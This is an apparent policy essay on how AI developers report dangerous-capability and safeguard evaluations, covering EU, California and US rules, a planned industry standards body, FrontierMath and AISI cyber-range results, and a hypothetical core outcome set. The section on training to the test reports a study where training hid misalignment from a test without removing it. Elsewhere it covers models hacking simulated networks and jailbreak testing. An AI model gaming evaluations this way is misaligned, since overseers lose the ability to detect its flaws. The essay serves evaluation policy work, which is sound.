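AI companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four joined later. METR counted 12 companies that had published one. Publishing a protocol is much easier than reporting on the same outcomes that a competitor reports.

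Legal deadlines may have helped. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. As in arthritis, this is before-and-after evidence, and the companies were also releasing more dangerous models at the time, which might have led them to write fuller frameworks anyway.

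The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what people who want to misuse the model could realistically do. Developers must also test how well their safeguards work and give evaluators adequate time, computing power and access to the model. With some exceptions, they must bring in independent external evaluators.

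The appendix doesn't prescribe a task set, metric, aggregation method or budget, so two developers could comply fully and still report cyber scores that aren't comparable. This matters because signatories base release decisions on whether they judge the risks acceptable, according to the summary of the Code in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The EU's AI Office can find mismatches more easily than the public because it receives the full model reports, while developers have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

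California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers choose their own tests, but when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

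In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law a year after it passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and argue that it needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so California's decision could influence what developers report elsewhere.

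SB 53 may already provide a route to shared outcomes. A developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a recognized body adopted a core set of outcomes, developers would have to address it in their frameworks, though the law wouldn't require them to run every test. In effect, they would have to explain publicly why they had left out an outcome, which the British funder's applicants did not have to do.

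The US government's voluntary tests are narrower. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The order also asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The August announcement left out the metrics and how officials would report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

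Attempts to find out more have largely failed. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

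| Instrument | What it specifies | What it leaves open | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks to assess; quality of testing | Tasks, metrics, aggregation, budget | EU AI Office; the public sees some summaries |
| SB 53 | Publication of risk assessments and their results | Choice of tests and metrics | The public |
| US voluntary tests | Hacking ability | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

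Companies could read the FDA's advice on arthritis trials and design their studies to match, but a developer that hasn't seen the US metrics can't do the same. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the largest companies had a chance to prepare that smaller competitors lacked.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, American developers face a process closer to drug approval than the program's name suggests. That would give the government considerable power to make them use shared outcomes, provided it published them.

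### The industry's planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own organization, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed organization is modeled on FINRA, a self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms.

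The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, news outlets had not reported a launch.

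Li (李佳) gives the most detailed account of the plans in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn summarizing reporting by The Information. The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. It would also set the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

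That last function would require at least some common measures, though it isn't clear whether members would have to publish their results on them. A benchmark that decides whether a model crosses a threshold might produce only a yes or no. The founders haven't decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing center. Its enforcement powers are also undecided.

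### Should the industry write the standards?

Much of the expertise is inside the companies. Their engineers know, for example, which harness settings a model needs to perform well, and outside testers have sometimes missed these settings. Testing is also expensive, and Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money to attract skilled staff and pay for computing. Even ARI, which opposes letting developers write the rules alone, accepts that developers' technical knowledge should inform the rules.

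None of this requires the companies to have the final say. Drug companies know their own products best, but regulators decide what evidence is enough for approval. Developers could likewise advise on harnesses and budgets while an independent panel chose the outcomes. It may be hard to keep the panel separate from the developers, however. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

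Supporters also expect an industry body to move faster than a government. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that formal international standards require consensus and that standards bodies review them only every few years. Leading AI models can change substantially within months. But the International Network of government institutes, a public body, finished its first guidance on automated evaluations only about seven months after its San Diego meeting. An industry body could also weaken a standard quickly, and ARI argues that developers have already backslid on some of their safety commitments.

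The main objection is that the companies would be choosing the measures others use to judge them. Rivalry gives some protection, since OpenAI and Google would probably resist a test that made only Anthropic look safe, but it does much less to stop them from leaving out an outcome on which all three do badly. For instance, if all three companies' safeguards failed in less common languages, none of them would gain much by proposing a test for that.

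Independent members would help. According to Li, the working group has considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible science advisers. But the group hadn't contacted everyone on its list, and advisers can't prevent an omission unless they have a vote or can publish their objections. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, makes a similar point about finance, where self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

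Competitors object that the founders could write rules that suit themselves. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the plan. These critics have their own interests, but the first round of evaluations isn't expected to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models.

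The US tests would also exempt open-weight models, according to people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). This is reasonable, because open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones and a small developer may be unable to afford the same tests as Google. The industry body could still include open-weight models once they reached its threshold.

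By then, though, the founders would have chosen the outcomes, and might have chosen ones that fit closed models. A closed developer can screen every request with a classifier and ban suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a high refusal rate on the original version is weak evidence of safety. A more useful outcome for these models would be what the model can do after an attacker has spent a fixed amount on removing its safeguards. Open-weight developers and the people who test their models are the most likely to ask for this measure, so leaving them out would make the core set worse even for comparing risks.

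The absence of open-weight developers from the testing program would matter less than their absence from the panel, because outsiders can run the core tests on an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission. Outsiders do need that permission to test a closed model with its safeguards off.

Specialists wrote the arthritis core set and regulators later endorsed it, which offers a compromise between industry control and rules written entirely by government. In an AI version, a mixed panel could choose the outcomes, experts from companies and institutes could decide the technical settings, and regulators could require developers to report each outcome or explain why it is missing. The evidence from medicine doesn't prove that such a requirement would work, but core sets that were published without any further push for their use have usually had little effect.

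## Keeping a shared measure useful as models improve

Requiring developers to report a shared measure helps only while their models still score differently on it. Many AI tests soon reach saturation, when most leading models score near the top. A core outcome set that tied developers to such tests could hold back better methods, and Canada's AI safety institute has the same concern about rigid standards. The recent histories of a mathematics test and a series of hacking tests show how quickly a measure can stop being useful and how its owner can respond.

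### A mathematics test that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a mathematics test, not a safety test, but its history is unusually well documented. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent a few weeks on a research question and turned the result into a problem that software could grade. Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025 with 50 problems and suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem 14 months after the launch, and that Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

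| Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | About 5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 2 |

Version 2 has 41 private problems, so the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra amounts to three problems and could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI made the second version of FrontierMath because many of the original problems were faulty. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had two AI models flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In June 2026 it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of the problems across all tiers were faulty.

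These errors can't explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Even if the grader had rejected every answer to the 19 faulty problems, leaving them out would have raised the launch score only to about 8%. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's score would have risen from 38% to about 62%, so perhaps half of the gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from the change of benchmark version. Running GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected problems would show how much does.

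The 97.6% is also OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI's earlier FrontierMath results may have differed from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

Epoch AI has already helped build a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). The test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but for now it separates models about as poorly as a saturated one.

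### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges have gone out of date even faster.

| Range | What it simulates | First success reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | May 2026, a newer Claude Mythos | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network at a research company | December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All 23 completed runs |

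The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the second of these results. The third comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which also reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and left out the weak route it had deliberately built into its earlier ranges. The models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

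GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. These results don't show which model is more reliable, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Time and cost distinguish the two models better. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Recording how much time and money each success takes can therefore keep a test useful for some time after success rates reach 100%.

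Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Readers can't work out the difference in difficulty from the scores either. The Last Ones has 32 planned steps, so AISI could report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average even though it never finished. Zero Energy has no planned route, so it has no list of steps to count.

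The new range also doesn't test whether a model can beat a company's security team. Zero Energy has automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, although in April AISI planned to simulate networks with real-time responses to attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

### What the setup error does to comparisons

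The models had an easier start on Zero Energy than AISI intended. They were supposed to break into an outward-facing computer first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers directly. Although they still had no login details, AISI considers their position similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

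The comparison between the three OpenAI models should still be valid if they all had the same head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite that head start, its failures are even stronger evidence of a gap. The error may also have made Zero Energy more like AISI's earlier ranges, where models started with a foothold by design.

Comparisons with later models will be harder. AISI hasn't yet reported results for other companies' models on Zero Energy, and it plans to split the next version into one test that starts outside the network and another that starts with a foothold. If a Google model succeeds in 7 of 12 runs from outside, it might be worse at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra, or it might have had a harder task. Running OpenAI's models on the corrected range would show which explanation is right. Comparing only the runs that start with a foothold would take less work, but that foothold may not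 give exactly the same access as the faulty router did.

The range would not stay equally difficult if it were left unchanged. Its software has only the security updates available before September 2026. Later models may learn from public sources about flaws discovered since then, which would make the same network easier for them to attack.

### Training to the test

A test can also lose its value when developers train their models on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas like those in a test of misaligned behavior. The model then misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

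A better score can still reflect a real improvement. The same researchers found that models also became better aligned after training on material that looked nothing like the test. This material consisted of fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

A core outcome set would give developers more reason to train to the test, and safeguard tests seem especially vulnerable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This is a sensible way to confirm that old attacks no longer work, but passing is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers would learn more if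 an outside body also tested both models on attacks that OpenAI had never seen.

Comparing a model's scores on test items its developer could and couldn't see is an easy way to check for training on the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and training on the accessible problems would have produced a gap in the other direction.

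### How medicine revises core outcome sets

Medical groups also update their core sets, but slowly. In 2019, OMERACT and a partner society replaced the core set for trials of hip and knee osteoarthritis, which dated from 1997. The set for psoriatic arthritis lasted from 2006 to 2016, when patients and researchers agreed to add fatigue. The 11 minimum standards for developing a core set don't require a review date.

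A revision that adds outcomes does little to disrupt comparisons with older trials. Both osteoarthritis sets include pain and physical function, so a reviewer can still compare trials from 2000 and 2022 on those outcomes, but may have no older data on quality of life, which the 2019 set added. Groups usually choose instruments in a separate step, so they can also adopt a better fatigue questionnaire without changing the outcome.

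Intervals of 10 or 20 years are tolerable in medicine because arthritis patients' symptoms change little from one decade to the next, but AI abilities change much faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, task length would grow about sixfold in a year and 34-fold in two. A two-year review cycle might suit a list of outcomes but would be far too slow for the tests themselves.

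### The remedies and their costs

The most important remedy is to keep measuring the same outcome while changing the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators start from the decision a test will inform, then identify the threat, the ability an attacker would need, and the level at which that ability becomes dangerous, before they design the test. The ability to take over a company's network will probably matter for years, even if each simulated network is useful as a test for only a few months.

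When a new test replaces an old one, their scores may mean different things. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog. The new version can separate leading models again, but the two scores don't show how much of the drop comes from harder vulnerabilities and how much from vulnerabilities the model had not seen in training.

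Test designers can delay saturation by including tasks that no current model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates at the four levels of its FrontierCyber suite.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite level leaves room to measure better models, but Irregular is paying to build and run challenges that no model can solve yet. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. This may be chance, or the levels may not match how difficult the challenges are for models.

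Adding version numbers takes almost no effort. Epoch AI also keeps the page for the first version of FrontierMath online, labeled "old". It saved the models' answers too, so when it found a fault in a grader in January 2026, it could regrade the answers without rerunning the models.

To connect scores across versions, testers can run the old and new tests on the same models, as METR did when it changed its tasks, or keep some of the old items in the new test as anchors. They have to do this while models still score differently on both tests. Suppose two models succeed in 40% and 70% of runs on an old network, and in 10% and 30% on a new one. Their odds of success are between five and six times as high on the old network. A later model that succeeds in half of its runs on the new network would therefore probably succeed in about 85% on the old one. Testers couldn't make this estimate if both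 models had already scored 100% on the old network.

AISI has carried out a similarly designed exercise, running seven models on both an existing range and a new one, with 122 runs in total. If each run cost as much as the median run on Zero Energy, the exercise would cost between $20,000 and $52,000 in model usage. That is modest compared with the cost of five months of expert work on a new range, but a small testing group might not be able to afford it several times a year. Developers would also have to keep a few old models available.

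The International Network recommends keeping test items private, which makes it harder to train models to the test but leaves fewer people able to find mistakes. Epoch AI released the major correction to FrontierMath 19 months after launch, once a developer with privileged access had noticed problems. Publishing retired items would let outsiders check old scores without exposing the current test.

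Finally, a review date makes the owners of a test decide whether to keep it. For cyber tests, a review every six months seems reasonable, with an earlier one if models from two developers score above 80%. A panel should set the rule in advance, because otherwise a developer could call for a new test whenever it fell behind. Each review takes experts' time, and each new version needs another round of linking.

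### An illustrative core set

The set below is a hypothetical example of how these remedies could work together. It has one outcome for each of three areas, and developers could also report anything else. It specifies the five elements of each outcome and the conditions that AI tests need.

| | Cyber capability | Biological uplift | Safeguard strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of runs in which the model completes the whole attack without human help | Success rate of novices with the model minus that of novices without it | Share of harmful requests answered under the best attack found |
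| Fixed | Safeguards off; no internet; start outside the network without login details; 20 runs at each of two budgets ($100 and $1,000 per run); cost per success | Safeguards off; controls with internet but no AI; 100 people per group; two days; public plan; both groups' success rates | Released product; $1,000 spent on attacks; share of harmless requests refused |
| Changes only with a new version | Simulated network | Safe laboratory task | Requests, grader and attack software |
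| Free | Harness and prompts | Recruitment; extra control groups | Extra attacks by the developer's own team |

The cost per success is the spending on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Developers would calculate it at public prices, because a company's internal costs for its own model could be much lower than what an attacker would pay. Comparing success rates at the two budgets shows whether a model's success rate is still rising with more spending.

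Turning off the internet makes the cyber test less realistic, but as Gekker and colleagues point out, a model with internet access may look up a known vulnerability instead of finding one. Because the harness isn't fixed, the cyber result compares systems, including both model and harness.

The uplift trial is the most expensive of the three, so a panel could require it only under certain conditions, as the rheumatoid arthritis set does with X-rays.

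### Two reports rewritten

Two invented companies, P and Q, first report their results in their own ways, so a reader can't compare them on hacking, biology or safeguards. P's model solved 85% of a set of hacking puzzles at least once in ten tries, made novices 1.8 times as likely to complete a biology task, and refused 99% of harmful requests. Q's model completed 61% of the steps in a network attack on average and raised novices' success rate on a biology task by 16 percentage points, and outside experts needed 30 hours to break its safeguards.

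Both companies then run the core set.

| Core outcome | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber (network version 2), $100 per run | 1 of 20 runs; $1,980 per success | 9 of 20 runs; $182 per success |
| Cyber (network version 2), $1,000 per run | 14 of 20 runs; $879 per success | 13 of 20 runs; $838 per success |
| Biology (task version 1) | 38% with the model, 21% without | 52% with the model, 36% without |
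| Safeguards (version 3), harmful requests answered | 4% | 22% |
| Safeguards (version 3), harmless requests refused | 9% | 2% |

The cyber results, now comparable, show that the models do about equally well with $1,000 per run, but Q's does much better with $100. Neither original report revealed this. If the models were equally good at the lower budget, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. An attacker who made many cheap attempts would pay about $182 per success with Q's model, compared with at least $879 with P's.

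The reader still can't tell how much of Q's advantage comes from its harness. To find out, someone would have to run both models with the same harness.

In biology, the gains are almost the same, at 17 and 16 points, although "1.8 times" had sounded larger. But 36% of Q's control group succeeded, compared with 21% of P's, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Q may have recruited more capable novices, in which case the two gains measure help to different kinds of people. The shared format reveals this problem, but only a joint trial or stricter recruitment rules would remove it.

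P's safeguards stopped more attacks, but they also refused more harmless requests. P may have built better safeguards or simply set them to refuse more. To separate these explanations, the companies could publish results at several levels of strictness.

The table also doesn't give an overall ranking, because a reader would first have to decide how much a cheap cyberattack matters compared with help for a novice biologist. If P tests its next model on version 3 of the network, nobody should compare the result with those in the table until testers have linked the two versions.

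### The case for waiting

Nobody yet knows which measures should become standard. Researchers haven't established how well success at attacking a simulated network predicts success against a company with active defenders, or how well performance on a safe laboratory task predicts the ability to make a weapon. A panel that chose now might settle on familiar, cheap tests. If legislators then wrote those tests into law, replacing them could take far longer than building new ones, and companies that did well on them would have reason to resist the change.

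A shared test could also make undetected failures more likely. The Anthropic experiment suggests that pressure to do well on one important test could stop it from working as a warning sign. At present, a model trained to pass one company's test may still fail another's. Mistakes would also spread more widely. If every developer had used Zero Energy in November, the faulty router could have affected all of their reports.

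### The case for starting now

Companies withdraw old models, so some comparisons become impossible if nobody makes them at the time. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all run the same network test under the same conditions since April, readers could now compare their progress over that period. But Thesis9 notes that no like-for-like comparison exists between GPT-6.2 Astra and other companies' models on Zero Energy.

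Waiting also doesn't protect anyone from bad measures, because developers already base release decisions on unvalidated tests. A flaw is easier to notice when several organizations use the same test. More than a third of the original problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors, yet the benchmark still showed a rise that few people had expected.

The two case histories suggest that a shared test need not freeze methods. Epoch AI corrected its test and helped build a harder one, and AISI moved from a weakly defended network to a hardened one within eight months. But both organizations could change their tests without anyone's permission. A body that needed broad agreement for every change might move more slowly, like the groups that took 10 or 20 years to revise the arthritis sets.

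Most of the case for waiting concerns particular tests, which quickly become outdated, and much less of it applies to outcomes such as the cost of a successful attack. A broad panel could therefore agree on the outcomes and test conditions now and review them every two years. It could let a small technical group choose the tests and replace any of them within weeks, provided the group publishes results for several models on both the old and new versions.
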